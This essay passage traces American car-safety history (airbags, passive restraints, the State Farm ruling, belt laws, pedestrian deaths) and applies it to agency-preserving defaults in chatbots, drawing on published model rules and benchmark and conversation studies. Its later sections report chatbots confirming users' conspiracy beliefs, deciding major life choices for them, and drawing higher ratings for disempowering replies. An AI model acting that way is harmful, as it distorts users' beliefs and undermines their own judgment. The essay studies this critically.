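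Early American airbags inflated with enough force to kill some occupants, and these deaths had little to do with reckless driving. The airbags were so forceful because hardly anyone wore a seat belt when regulators drew up the airbag requirement, so the airbag had to stop an unbelted adult man.

The same force is more dangerous to a smaller person. A force that slows a 170-pound man at 30 G would accelerate a 50-pound child at about 100 G. The danger is greater still for someone close enough to hit the airbag while it is expanding. An unbelted child can slide toward the dashboard when the driver brakes, a rear-facing infant seat in the front puts the baby's head near the airbag, and a short driver may have to sit close to the steering wheel.

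Winston and colleagues mention a claim that airbags had killed more than 100 children and small adults in low-speed crashes, and press reports that airbags had saved about 3,000 people. If both figures are right and cover the same period, airbags killed about one person for every 30 they saved. This is still a large net benefit, but the net figure doesn't show who was harmed. In that figure, an adult who survived a fast crash offsets a child who died in a slow one and would probably have lived without the airbag.

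Manufacturers redesigned frontal airbags for the 1998 and 1999 model years, after NHTSA let them certify the bags with a sled test that less forceful designs could pass. Later models have "advanced" airbags, which either switch off for a small passenger or inflate in a way that poses less risk. Deaths caused by airbags became rare, but parents were also moving children to the back seat, so we can't tell from the decline alone how much the redesigns contributed.

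Children should still ride in the back seat, and somebody has to put them there on every trip. Pickups and some other vehicles have little or no back seat, so some had a manual switch for the passenger airbag. The driver had to turn the airbag off for a child and remember to turn it back on for an adult, which made the protection active.

An airbag inflates without any help from the occupant, but its safety depends on where that person sits and whether they wear a seat belt. Its designers therefore had to make assumptions about behavior. They expected people not to buckle up, but by the time airbags were common, most people in the front seats did.

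### People outside the car

Pedestrians can't buckle up or choose the car that hits them. Jackson, Raymond and Macek (2026), in *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, a report for the Governors Highway Safety Association, compare pedestrian deaths with all other American traffic deaths:

| Year | Pedestrian deaths | All other traffic deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 5,494 | 29,990 |
| 2022 | 7,593 | 35,128 |
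| 2024 | 7,080 | 32,174 |
| Change, 2015 to 2024 | +29 percent | +7 percent |

The last column includes motorcyclists and cyclists as well as people in vehicles. The contrast is sharper over the longer period from 2009 to 2023, when pedestrian deaths rose by 80 percent and all other traffic deaths by 13 percent (Carrier Management, 2025). Jackson and colleagues project 6,732 pedestrian deaths for 2025, down 7 percent from the year before and the third annual fall in a row. That is still roughly 70 percent above the 2009 number (Streetsblog USA, 2026).

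This pattern of safer occupants and more pedestrian deaths resembles what Peltzman predicted, but his theory requires drivers to hit more people, and the crash data suggest they hit fewer. Jackson and colleagues report that 4 percent of recorded pedestrian crashes were fatal in 2015 and 10.1 percent in 2024. Together with the death counts, these rates imply that recorded pedestrian crashes fell by about half. A drop that large may mean that fewer minor crashes were being recorded. Taken at face value, though, the figures suggest that pedestrian crashes became deadlier rather than more frequent.

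Vehicle shape is one likely reason. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2024 IIHS study in which pedestrians hit by vehicles with tall, blunt front ends had a 43.6 percent higher risk of death than those hit by vehicles with low, sloped ones. Among pedestrians killed in 2024 for whom the vehicle type was known, 50.4 percent were struck by light trucks, which include SUVs, pickups and vans, and 40.6 percent by passenger cars. These shares also depend on how many of each vehicle type are on the road, so they don't by themselves show that light trucks are more dangerous.

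Vehicle shape probably explains only part of the rise in pedestrian deaths. If the proportion of vehicles with tall, blunt fronts went up by 20 percentage points and nothing else changed, a 43.6 percent higher risk would increase deaths by less than 9 percent. Speed, lighting and road design matter too, and over three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in 2024 happened after dark. The 7 percent fall projected for 2025 can't be mainly due to vehicle design, since the mix of vehicles on the road changes too slowly.

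Jackson and colleagues also blame weight, but a vehicle's extra weight matters much less to a pedestrian than to someone in another car. If a 165-pound pedestrian is carried along by the vehicle that hits them, they reach about 95 percent of its original speed if it weighs 3,300 pounds and about 98 percent if it weighs 6,600.

In a head-on crash, a heavier vehicle protects its occupants partly by making the crash worse for the people in the other vehicle. Suppose two 3,300-pound cars collide at 30 miles per hour each and stop dead, so each changes speed by 30 miles per hour. If one of them weighs 6,600 pounds instead, its speed changes by only 20 miles per hour, while the lighter car's changes by 40. If the other driver then buys an equally heavy vehicle, both changes return to 30, and the extra weight no longer helps either driver in this crash.

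Economists call this an external cost. The vehicle's buyer gets the protection, while other people bear some of the added danger and have no say in the purchase. By contrast, belts and collapsible steering columns harm people outside the car only if they lead drivers to take more risks.

Pedestrian-protection standards are meant to make the outside of the car absorb energy as the inside does. The sheet metal of a hood gives way when a head hits it, but the engine underneath does not, so a gap of about four inches between them gives the head room to slow down (De Haven's stopping distance). Softer, deeper bumpers spread the force on the leg and limit how far the knee bends.

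European rules require cars to pass pedestrian safety tests in which dummy heads and legs strike the front of the car. Some models have hoods that pop up to widen the gap above the engine, and a few have had an airbag that covers the stiffest areas. These features protect pedestrians without requiring them to do anything, but they give the buyer almost no benefit, so manufacturers have little reason to include them unless a law requires it or a safety rating rewards it.

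### When built-in protection works as claimed

Built-in protection is most likely to work as its designers promise if it suits everyone who will encounter it and if users can't easily trade the added safety for something they want more. It also must not shift the danger to other people. The devices discussed so far meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Device | Would a driver notice it and take more risk? | Does it suit all occupants? | Does it endanger people outside? |
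|---|---|---|---|
| Energy-absorbing steering column | Hardly ever | Mostly, though the permitted force may be too high for older drivers | No |
| Early airbag | Possibly, but the evidence is weak | No, it could kill children and small adults | Only if the driver takes more risk |
| Antilock brakes | Probably, by following more closely | Yes, if the driver uses them properly | Only if the driver takes more risk |
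| Taller, heavier vehicle | Possibly | Mostly | Yes, even with careful driving |

A crash test with one size of dummy can't show whether a device endangers people of other sizes, leads drivers to take more risks, or harms people outside the vehicle. Dummies of several sizes, placed where people actually sit, would have shown more of the danger from early airbags. Researchers have to compare crashes among people with and without the device to detect risk compensation, and count deaths outside the vehicle as well as inside to detect harm to others. Regulators also have to repeat these checks, because habits and vehicles can change long after a design passes its tests.

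## How built-in protection came to be required by law

Airbags work without any action by the driver, but they first have to be installed. American regulators first proposed requiring passive restraints in 1969, and Congress did not require airbags in every new car until 1991. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, Justice White (1983) counted about 60 official notices over which federal officials had imposed, amended, rescinded, reimposed and again rescinded the passive restraint requirement. Anyone who wants to require AI developers to adopt protective defaults could face a similar struggle.

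| Year | What happened | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Congress created a regulator with power over car design | Public alarm about road deaths |
| 1972 | The regulator required passive restraints from August 1975 | Its new legal power |
| 1976 | The Secretary of Transportation suspended the requirement | His expectation of public resistance |
| 1977 | His successor restored it, starting with 1982 models | A new administration, and an estimate of 12,000 lives saved a year |
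| 1981 | NHTSA rescinded it | Another new administration, and an industry losing money |
| 1983 | The Supreme Court overturned the rescission | Insurers who were willing to sue |
| 1984 | The Department of Transportation restored it, with a way out through belt laws | The Court's ruling |
| 1991 | Congress required airbags specifically | Legislators, after airbags were already common |

### A regulator with power over design

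In *Wrong Turn*, Malcolm Gladwell (2001) begins the story at a 1958 traffic safety meeting in Albany, New York. Haddon, just out of public health school, asked the chairman, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, what data he was using. Moynihan had none. Haddon won him over, and the next year Moynihan published the influential article "Epidemic on the Highways". In 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader, another admirer of Haddon, made the case to a much larger audience in his bestseller *Unsafe at Any Speed*.

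Statistics showed the size of the problem, but individual cases helped legislators see that it was solvable. Nader recalls a Senate hearing at which a pediatrician described a collision between two cars. The driver with a collapsible steering column walked away, and the driver without one died. Senator Warren Magnuson immediately understood that a crash could happen without an injury.

As the legal scholars Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst recount in *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously in 1966, even though a Senate report estimated that one in six Americans worked in making, supplying or servicing cars. The Act let the agency that became NHTSA set standards for every new car, provided the standards were practicable and objective and met a need for safety. The agency could also make manufacturers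 develop equipment they would not otherwise have pursued, a power known as technology forcing.

The first standards forced little change. Congress told the agency to base them on existing standards, which officials understood to mean the specifications for the government's own vehicles. NHTSA later linked 18 life-saving technologies in passenger cars to its standards. Manufacturers had voluntarily introduced all 18 before the relevant standard, and 14 were already in at least half of new cars when their standards took effect.

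Mashaw and Harfst therefore doubt that the standards deserve credit for every life these technologies saved. This is a fair objection to NHTSA's totals, but requiring manufacturers to install a device can still put it in cars that would otherwise have lacked it.

### Passive restraints in court and in Congress

Airbags were a much more ambitious demand. Carmakers believed that safety did not sell, and the equipment was expensive. NHTSA later estimated that its standards added about $839 to the cost of a 2001 car, including about $397 for airbags.

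Companies could challenge a standard in court before anyone had tried to comply with it. According to Mashaw and Harfst, this put the agency in an almost impossible position. Judges wanted real-world evidence that a technology was practicable, but the agency was trying to require technologies because few cars had them. It lost six of the ten rulemaking cases litigated between 1968 and 1978. In Chrysler's 1972 case, the court accepted the decision to require passive restraints but threw out most of the rule because it found the test method not objective enough.

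Cary Coglianese, another legal scholar, disputes Mashaw and Harfst's broader claim that such defeats drove NHTSA away from making rules, pointing out that the agency went on issuing many. Mashaw and Harfst reply that most of the later rules had no measurable effect on costs or deaths. Counting rules seems a poor way to settle this, since a count gives the airbag requirement the same weight as a minor amendment.

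The Chrysler ruling left the starter interlock in place. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had championed the device. The agency had objected that it wasn't passive, but the interlock entered the proposed rule after Ford officials met President Nixon. When Congress gave in to the public revolt against the interlock in 1974, it also took away some of the agency's independence by giving itself a veto over any standard that manufacturers could meet with something other than seat belts.

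In December 1976, Secretary of Transportation William Coleman found passive restraints technically and economically feasible, but suspended the requirement because he feared another round of widespread resistance. He proposed a demonstration with up to 500,000 cars to win people over. His successor, Brock Adams, thought the demonstration unnecessary and restored the requirement within months. A federal appeals court upheld the new rule, and Congress did not use its veto.

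Letting manufacturers choose between airbags and automatic seat belts weakened the 1977 rule. NHTSA had expected airbags in 60 percent of new cars, but by 1981 carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent. Most of these belts would be easy to detach and leave detached. A detached belt would be an active measure, protecting only people who chose to buckle it. NHTSA said it couldn't reliably predict an increase in belt use of even 5 percentage points, though the rule needed about 13 to justify its cost. The agency then rescinded the requirement.

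There was also a political reason. Ronald Reagan had campaigned on deregulation and blamed regulations, including safety rules, for the car industry's losses. Mashaw and Harfst find it implausible that safety rules caused the losses, because NHTSA had put no significant new safety rule into effect since 1974.

### The State Farm decision

The insurance company State Farm and a trade association of insurers challenged the rescission. Insurers pay for many crash injuries, so they had a financial reason to sue and enough money to do it well. The motorists whom airbags would save had more at stake, but none of them could know in advance that they would need one.

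The carmakers argued that a court should treat the withdrawal of a rule as leniently as a decision never to make one. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in June 1983. The 1966 law covered orders "revoking" a standard as well as those establishing one, and Justice White reasoned that an agency reversing a settled policy must explain why. Judges may not replace the agency's judgment with their own, but they can check whether it considered the important aspects of the problem and connected its decision to the evidence.

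NHTSA failed this test most clearly on airbags. If owners were going to detach automatic belts, the obvious remedy was to stop accepting those belts and require airbags. The agency's decision did not discuss that option at all, although the agency still regarded airbags as effective. Its lawyers offered reasons in court, including possible problems in small cars, but the Court would consider only reasons that the agency itself had given at the time. All nine justices agreed on this point.

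The justices split five to four on detachable belts. NHTSA had treated a detached automatic belt as equivalent to an ordinary belt, since both require someone to act. White objected that an ordinary belt has to be fastened on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Inertia therefore, he wrote, "works in favor of, not against, use of the protective device". Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists wore belts at least occasionally, and White thought many of them might leave an automatic belt attached.

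This argument is about defaults, and the direct evidence for it was weak. In surveys, belt use was more than twice as high in cars with automatic belts, but those cars also had interlocks and their buyers were not typical. The four justices who dissented on this point thought NHTSA had adequately explained why it wouldn't rely on the surveys. The majority accepted that the agency could discount the surveys, but faulted it for ignoring inertia, which its own studies had found to be important. The majority also faulted NHTSA for not separately considering a belt that could not be detached but would spool out to let people leave the car.

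The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA without ordering anyone to install airbags, and the agency could have rescinded the rule again with a better explanation. The ruling also depended on Adams having finished his rule in 1977. Several other safety rules were still only proposals when Reagan took office, and his appointees could drop or delay those with much less legal risk. Mashaw and Harfst point out that courts are unlikely to intervene when an agency never makes a decision.

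### The 1984 compromise and the 1991 statute

After the ruling, the Department of Transportation required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years starting September 1, 1986, according to a later Justice Department brief. But the Department of Transportation offered to drop the requirement if state belt-use laws covered enough of the population.

Carmakers lobbied for state seat belt laws to try to replace the passive-restraint requirement, which applied to manufacturers, with mandates on individuals. The requirement survived, and states passed belt laws as well.

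Carmakers could still comply without airbags. Changing that required an act of Congress. From 1981, John Dingell of Michigan, whose district included Ford's headquarters, chaired the House committee responsible for auto safety. Over nine years, the Senate passed, without opposition, three bills that would have made NHTSA act on various safety measures, but all three died in the House. In 1989, the columnist Jack Anderson accused Dingell of stalling almost every important auto safety proposal.

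The Intermodal Surface Transportation Efficiency Act of 1991 finally required NHTSA to mandate airbags for the driver and front passenger. They had to be in 95 percent of new cars by the 1997 model year and in all new cars after that. For light trucks, the requirement was 80 percent by the 1998 model year and 100 percent after that. The law passed under George H. W. Bush, who had earlier chaired Reagan's task force on regulatory relief.

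By then, airbags were in widespread use, which presumably made the law easier to pass. The law was also harder to challenge in court, because Congress does not have to justify a requirement to judges the way an agency does. The need for that justification had stopped the first rule in 1972.

Public opinion helped create the regulator in 1966, but motorists' complaints led to limits on its powers in 1974, and voters elected a president hostile to regulation in 1980. The requirement survived because insurers and judges revived it after the regulator had turned against it, and Congress later closed the loophole that the regulator had left open.

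### Did faith in airbags delay belt laws?

Gladwell argues that Haddon's followers fought for the wrong thing. Nader wrote in 1965 that the seat belt should already be obsolete and an inflatable restraint could take its place. In the early 1970s, when Australia was showing that belt laws worked, he did not campaign for them in the United States. James Gregory, who ran NHTSA under President Ford, thinks such laws might have passed with Nader's support. Richard Peet, a congressional aide who founded a group to promote belts, says some of Nader's associates accused him of selling out the airbag movement.

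Joan Claybrook, who ran NHTSA in the late 1970s, was just as pessimistic about belt laws. She wrote in 1984 that they were unlikely to pass or be acceptable to large numbers of people, but New York passed one that year.

Advocates also overestimated airbags even though better evidence was available. A 1973 General Motors study estimated that airbags would cut an unbelted driver's risk of death by 18 percent, fairly close to the 12 to 14 percent reduction they later achieved. Leonard Evans, who worked for General Motors for many years, says NHTSA dismissed the study because it came from the industry.

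Claybrook and Nader had reasons for their position. Claybrook says only about 12 percent of people used belts at the time, and that the belts were terribly designed. Nader thought belt laws would be hard to enforce and expected a "mindless reaction" against them, given what he calls America's libertarian streak. The revolt against the interlock supported that expectation. Claybrook also says she wrote to every governor asking for belt laws, and none would help. One of her former aides agreed that she never made a dedicated effort to get them, so the governors' indifference may not have been the only obstacle.

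Their political forecast was still wrong, as Nader more or less concedes. He told Gladwell he had thought it would be very hard to get belt use to 50 percent.

An earlier change of strategy could have saved many lives. The rise in belt use over the three years after 1984 implies a 13 percent reduction in deaths, or about 4,000 lives a year at the 1984 death toll. By the same calculation, raising use to 80 percent, the level Gladwell reports for the Australian state of Victoria, would save about 9,600 a year. A ten-year delay would therefore have led to between 40,000 and 96,000 more deaths. Both figures are probably too high, because the riskiest drivers are the least likely to obey belt laws and many cars of the 1970s had less effective belts.

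An airbag in every car would have prevented roughly as many deaths as the lower of these estimates, but only after most older cars had left the road.

An airbag protects even people who aren't wearing belts, so Gladwell overstates the case when he says its effectiveness depends on a belt. By his own figures, a belt reduces the risk of death by 43 percent, an airbag alone by 13 percent, and the two together by 47 percent. The airbag therefore removes 13 percent of an unbelted person's risk but only about 7 percent of the risk that remains for someone wearing a belt. Haddon wrote in 1984 that automatic protection should be the baseline for everyone, with belts as a supplement for people who would use them. Gladwell calls this backward. Belts do protect their users more than airbags do, but Haddon's approach makes sense for a population that mostly doesn't buckle up.

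### The comparison with other countries

Gladwell also relies on Evans's calculation that the United States would have had about 160,000 fewer road deaths between 1979 and 1997 if deaths had fallen as fast as in Canada or Australia. Gladwell is careful not to blame Haddon for all of these. Evans (2014), in *Traffic Fatality Reductions*, extended the comparison to 25 other countries, using a simple measure:

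deaths relative to maximum = 100 × (deaths in a given year) / (deaths in the country's worst year)

American traffic deaths peaked at 54,589 in 1972 and fell to 32,367 in 2011, or 59 percent of the peak. Dutch traffic deaths also peaked in 1972 but fell to 19 percent of their peak by 2011. If the United States had matched the Dutch decline, about 22,000 fewer people would have died in 2011. Deaths fell proportionally further from their peak in all 25 other countries in the comparison than in the United States.

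Dividing by each country's own peak removes fixed differences, such as size, but not differences in growth. A country whose population and driving grow faster will look worse even if its roads become safer at the same rate. George Paulikas, a reader of American Scientist (2002), similarly objected that Evans's earlier measure, deaths per vehicle, ignores how much people drive. The National Academies regard deaths per distance traveled as essential for judging most road safety measures.

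Evans partly answers this with figures for Great Britain. Between 1970 and 2011, deaths per kilometer fell by 77 percent in the United States and 89 percent in Britain. If the American rate had fallen by as much as the British rate, about 16,700 fewer people would have died in the United States in 2011. The simpler measure puts that number at 19,400. Extra driving therefore explains some of the gap with Britain, but not most of it.

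Geography is a less convincing explanation. NHTSA found that the death rate per mile on rural local roads in 2013 was 6.6 times the rate on urban interstates, so a more rural country will tend to have a higher death rate. Because America was already more rural than the Netherlands in 1972, geography can help explain why its roads are more dangerous now, but it doesn't readily explain why they improved more slowly.

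Gladwell's harder problem is attributing the gap to airbags. Countries also differed in how they policed speeding and drunk driving, and the American lag continued long after belt laws had spread. Sauber-Schatz, Ederer and colleagues, in *Vital Signs*, report that crash deaths per person fell by 31 percent in the United States between 2000 and 2013, compared with an average of 56 percent in 19 other high-income countries. American belt use was rising over roughly the same years, and nearly all new cars had airbags. A mistaken strategy in the 1970s can't explain much of the later difference. Evans's comparison is good evidence that the United States missed chances to save lives, but it doesn't reliably show how many it missed because of airbags.

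The campaign for airbags may well have held back belt laws in the 1970s, but under the 1984 compromise, the threat of a passive-restraint mandate gave carmakers a reason to lobby for them. That threat was not the only cause of belt laws. Gladwell credits a coalition of medical groups with the New York law, and Australia had passed its laws without any such threat.

Airbags and seat belts needed both engineering and institutions to protect people. Engineers showed Haddon a working airbag in 1968, but it took regulators, insurers, judges and legislators another three decades to get one into every new car. Seat belts were in cars much sooner, but most people didn't wear them until states passed laws requiring it.

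## AI defaults meant to preserve human agency

Writers on AI already cite the history of car safety, but mostly to argue for regulation in general. The essay *Unsafe at Any Algorithm* uses the long delays over seat belts and airbags to show how industries resist safety rules by denying the harm, then calling for more study, then saying the market will fix the problem. Its most useful point is that buyers can't judge hazards they can't observe, such as a suspension that makes a car likely to roll over. It goes too far in giving regulation all the credit, since carmakers introduced many safety devices before any rule required them. It also draws the same lesson from belts and airbags, although only airbags are passive.

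No published work seems to apply the distinction between passive and active protection to AI and human agency. The case for agency-preserving defaults therefore combines injury research with separate studies of chatbots, and the link between them is an extrapolation.

### The argument from injury prevention

People who want to keep thinking for themselves while using a chatbot have to check its claims, ask for a hint when it would be easier to get the answer, and notice when they are letting it settle a moral question. They have to do this in every conversation. On-screen warnings and AI-literacy courses depend on this repeated effort. In injury prevention, fewer people take a precaution when it requires more effort and repetition, and the people most at risk are the least likely to take it. If chatbots are similar, warnings will mostly help users who were already careful.

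Experience probably won't correct this, because nearly every unbelted trip ends without injury, and most decisions that people hand to a chatbot presumably turn out fine too. Any loss of judgment would build up slowly, and the person losing it may find it hard to notice.

A default reaches people who never open the settings, so a mild default could prevent more harm than a stronger optional tool. Invented numbers can illustrate this. Suppose that an optional study mode prevents half of some harm among people who turn it on, that 10 percent of users do so, and that everyone else runs twice their risk. Without the mode, the people who turn it on would account for about 5 percent of the expected harm, so the mode would prevent less than 3 percent of the total. Now suppose that a default prevents 15 percent of the harm among people who leave it on, that 80 percent do so, and that everyone else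 runs twice their risk. The default would prevent 10 percent of the total.

A developer can also change how a chatbot behaves for all its users in a day, whereas new car safety equipment spreads only as people replace their old cars. The developer can remove a protection just as quickly, which a carmaker can't do with the collapsible steering columns in cars it has already sold.

### How a default gets into a conversation

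Developers shape a chatbot's default behavior by first training a language model on a huge amount of text, then adjusting it, partly by rewarding responses that people prefer. They also write down how they want their models to behave. Anthropic published a new version of its rules for its Claude models in January 2026. In *Claude's new constitution*, the company describes these rules as a crucial part of training but admits that the model's outputs might not always live up to them.

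The companies that build products on a model also shape its behavior, usually through standing instructions that the user may never see. Anthropic calls these companies operators, and its *Claude's Constitution* allows them to change or restrict the default behaviors and to decide whether users may change them too. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* similarly allows users and operators, whom OpenAI calls developers, to override the defaults but not the root-level rules. Most of an earlier edition consisted of guidelines that they could override, according to OpenAI's post *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

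The interface also determines how much work it takes to turn a protection on or off, for example through a button for a study mode or a box for permanent personal instructions.

An agency-preserving default might make a chatbot ask what the user means before guessing, offer a hint before the answer, leave value judgments to the user, or admit how uncertain it is. Anthropic, for example, wants Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views, foster independent thinking over reliance, and acknowledge when it is unsure. One reason is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them all toward its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

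Anthropic accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection, such as that of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn to write it. The exceptions are when the person has said they want to improve, or when Claude can reasonably infer that dependence isn't in their interest. This seems sensible, but it makes the protection partly active, because it depends in part on what the user says. A student who writes "I'm trying to learn this" is more likely to get a hint than one who only pastes in the homework question, though the second student may need the hint more. Asking each user whether they want to learn may not solve this, because Anthropic also counts unnecessary clarifying questions on simple tasks as a fault.

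OpenAI stresses a different side of autonomy, the freedom to use and customize the tool as one likes. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if OpenAI's models decided which instructions to obey based on the company's own view of what is good for society, OpenAI would end up ruling on moral questions very broadly. That is a serious reason for restraint, but the freedom to customize can conflict with protecting people's judgment. Someone who tells a chatbot to make all their decisions is exercising that freedom and may be weakening their judgment.

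Regardless of the operator's instructions, Claude should by default tell users what it can't help with, avoid psychologically manipulating them against their own interests, and never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. These protections don't include fostering independent thinking, so an operator could presumably build a homework app that always gives the answer. OpenAI has promised never to use its standing instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT, but the promise doesn't cover what other companies build with its models.

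Someone also has to check whether models follow the rules. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes tests for this. The tests come from OpenAI itself, which raises the same worry as NHTSA's evaluations of its own standards.

### From warnings to fixed behavior

| Measure | What the user must do to get the protection | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-literacy lessons and warnings | Remember the advice and act on it in every conversation | The user, by ignoring it |
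| Optional study mode | Know it exists and turn it on | The user, by leaving it off |
| Default that people can switch off | Nothing | The user or the operator, as well as the developer |
| Behavior fixed by the developer | Nothing | Only the developer |

The last two rows are passive in the sense that nobody has to ask for the protection, but they vary a lot in what the user has to do next. A chatbot that corrects a false statement unprompted is fairly close to an airbag, since the user gets the correction without doing anything. A note that an answer is uncertain is more like a seat belt reminder, since it helps only if the person acts on it. A chatbot that withholds the answer until the user has tried the problem works like a seat belt interlock. Angry drivers got Congress to end the interlock requirement in 1974, and annoyed chatbot users have an easier way out because they can open a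 competitor's app. A deeper objection is that agency may require people to act, in which case no fully passive measure could protect it.

### How strongly defaults steer people

The case for defaults depends on people keeping them. *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations. That is large for behavioral research, though the effect varied widely between studies.

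The evidence on nudges in general (changes to how people see a choice that leave all the options open) looks much weaker than it once did. *The Effectiveness of Nudging* (Mertens, Herberz and colleagues, 2022) combined more than 200 studies and estimated an average effect of about 0.43 standard deviations. Journals are more likely to publish positive results, and when *No Evidence for Nudging After Adjusting for Publication Bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reanalyzed the data to correct for this, the average fell to 0.04. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials in academic journals with all the trials run by two American nudge units, published or not. The nudges in the journal trials changed behavior by an average of 8.7 percentage points, and those in the nudge units' trials by 1.4.

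Defaults may still have an effect even though the average is near zero, because the pooled studies also covered reminders and information. Maier and colleagues pointed out that some nudges may work even if the average one doesn't. But the 0.68 estimate for defaults is probably too high as well, since failed studies may also have gone unpublished.

The best-known default studies also concern a single choice, such as whether to join a pension plan, where opting out takes some paperwork. A chatbot user meets the default in every conversation, may be annoyed by it each time, and can get around it by typing "just tell me the answer". This makes the default more like the belt buzzer of 1972 than a pension plan. Inertia can also keep a protection switched off. Justice White thought inertia would keep automatic belts attached, but a belt that someone has detached tends to stay detached, and a saved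 instruction never to ask questions tends to stay in place.

### What chatbots did in 2025

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for six behaviors that the researchers think support human agency. The results date from September 2025, and developers have since released newer generations of models.

For each behavior, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 3,000 imaginary user messages and rate their quality. They kept the best 2,000 and chose 500 varied ones from those. Another model, o3, then scored each chatbot's response by taking points off ten. In one test, a statistics student asks for help understanding why a measure of fit keeps falling, but doesn't want a direct explanation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from October 2024, suggested an experiment and asked guiding questions, and got ten points. Claude 3 Haiku, from March 2024, explained the answer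 and got zero.

| Behavior | What a supportive response does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid value manipulation | Accepts the user's unusual values instead of steering them toward conventional ones | 42.1 percent |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false claim that the user has made in passing | 39.6 percent |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user, even when asked to make it | 39.2 percent |
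| Encourage learning | Guides the user without giving away the answer | 33.5 percent |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser | 33.0 percent |
| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial missing information | 24.2 percent |

Sturgeon and colleagues see a tension between supporting agency and training models to follow instructions. In the test on major life decisions, the user asks the chatbot to decide and argues that it should, so supporting the user's agency means pushing back. The typical model hesitated and then recommended a course of action anyway. Models from xAI scored lowest, at 17.8 percent, and Anthropic's scored highest, at 59.5 percent. Instruction-following can't fully explain the results, though, because xAI's models did best at correcting misinformation, which also requires pushing back.

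Some of the scores depend on contestable views about agency. In the value manipulation tests, a user might care more about palindromes than about money, and a chatbot loses points for steering them toward the money, though a good friend might do the same. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall but did worst on these tests, at 25.1 percent. Sturgeon and colleagues also note that some people would see nudging as a limit on agency, an objection that would apply to any default.

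People don't agree much about these judgments either. The researchers had 468 people assess 900 of the responses and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Individuals agreed with the average of the other raters at only 0.32, while o3 agreed with the human average at 0.58. The result for o3 is reassuring, but the low agreement among people means that what it judges is poorly defined, a problem road safety researchers didn't have when counting deaths.

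Defaults changed quickly between model generations, which is the most worrying result for anyone relying on them. Claude 3.5 models from 2024 scored between 89 and 94 percent on maintaining social boundaries, while the Claude 4 models of 2025 scored between 12 and 24 percent. Scores for asking clarifying questions rose, from under 10 percent in 12 older models to between 62 and 81 percent in four models from the summer of 2025. A default can also be fragile within a single model, which matters because operators routinely add instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked clarifying questions unusually often for its time, but almost any addition to the message, such as a word limit, made it ask fewer.

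The benchmark covers one-message exchanges in English with imaginary users. It measures whether a model behaves in ways that ought to support agency, but not whether people gain agency as a result. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge this, warn developers against optimizing for the score, and call for randomized trials.

### What happens in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025, about 60 percent of them with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Since a transcript rarely reveals what someone values, they mostly measured the *potential* for each, on a scale from none to severe.

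Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, conversations with severe potential to distort a user's view of reality, made up 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In some of them, Claude confirmed a user's belief that intelligence agencies or relatives were conspiring against them. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer, but each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, a rate of 0.076 percent would mean 76,000 cases a day.

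Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 percent of those about software, which made up around 40 percent of use. A default that made Claude slower to provide code would therefore mostly burden people at little risk.

The researchers also looked for signs that the potential had become real, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had drafted. They found that users had adopted or acted on distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had taken distorted actions in 0.018 percent. These are probably underestimates, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back to tell it.

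The findings offer some support for the claim that the people most at risk are the most dependent. Disempowerment potential rose with users' reliance on Claude and with their vulnerability. But the same model rated all three from the same transcript, and the definitions overlap. Repeatedly asking "what should I do" counts toward distorted action, while asking to be told what to do before nearly everything counts as dependency, so some of the correlation comes from the definitions themselves. Over 95 percent of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is a weaker check than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a rater who always chose "mild" would be within one level of everything except "severe".

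User ratings give developers a reason not to fix the problem. Carmakers used to believe that safety didn't sell, and an unsafe AI product may sell slightly better than a safe one. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users had apparently adopted false beliefs. Users gave much lower ratings to conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgments, probably because those signs often included regret.

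Training on human preferences doesn't seem to correct this by itself. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering responses, generated 32 responses to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used a standard preference model (the kind that supplies the reward in training) to select the best. The selected responses were about as disempowering as the unfiltered ones. That is better than the user ratings would suggest, but a developer who wants an agency-preserving default will have to build it in deliberately.

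Disempowerment potential also became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially after May 2025, around the time Anthropic released its Claude 4 models, which did badly on social boundaries in HumanAgencyBench. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model, because it was gradual and different people may have started leaving ratings.

They also give two reasons against protecting everyone in the same way. First, losing a skill isn't necessarily disempowering. People who can no longer navigate by the stars, for example, have GPS. Second, someone in an acute crisis needs help staying safe before anything else, so a chatbot that responded with questions about their values could do harm. Designers of early airbags made a similar mistake by planning for one kind of occupant.

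### Feeling more capable

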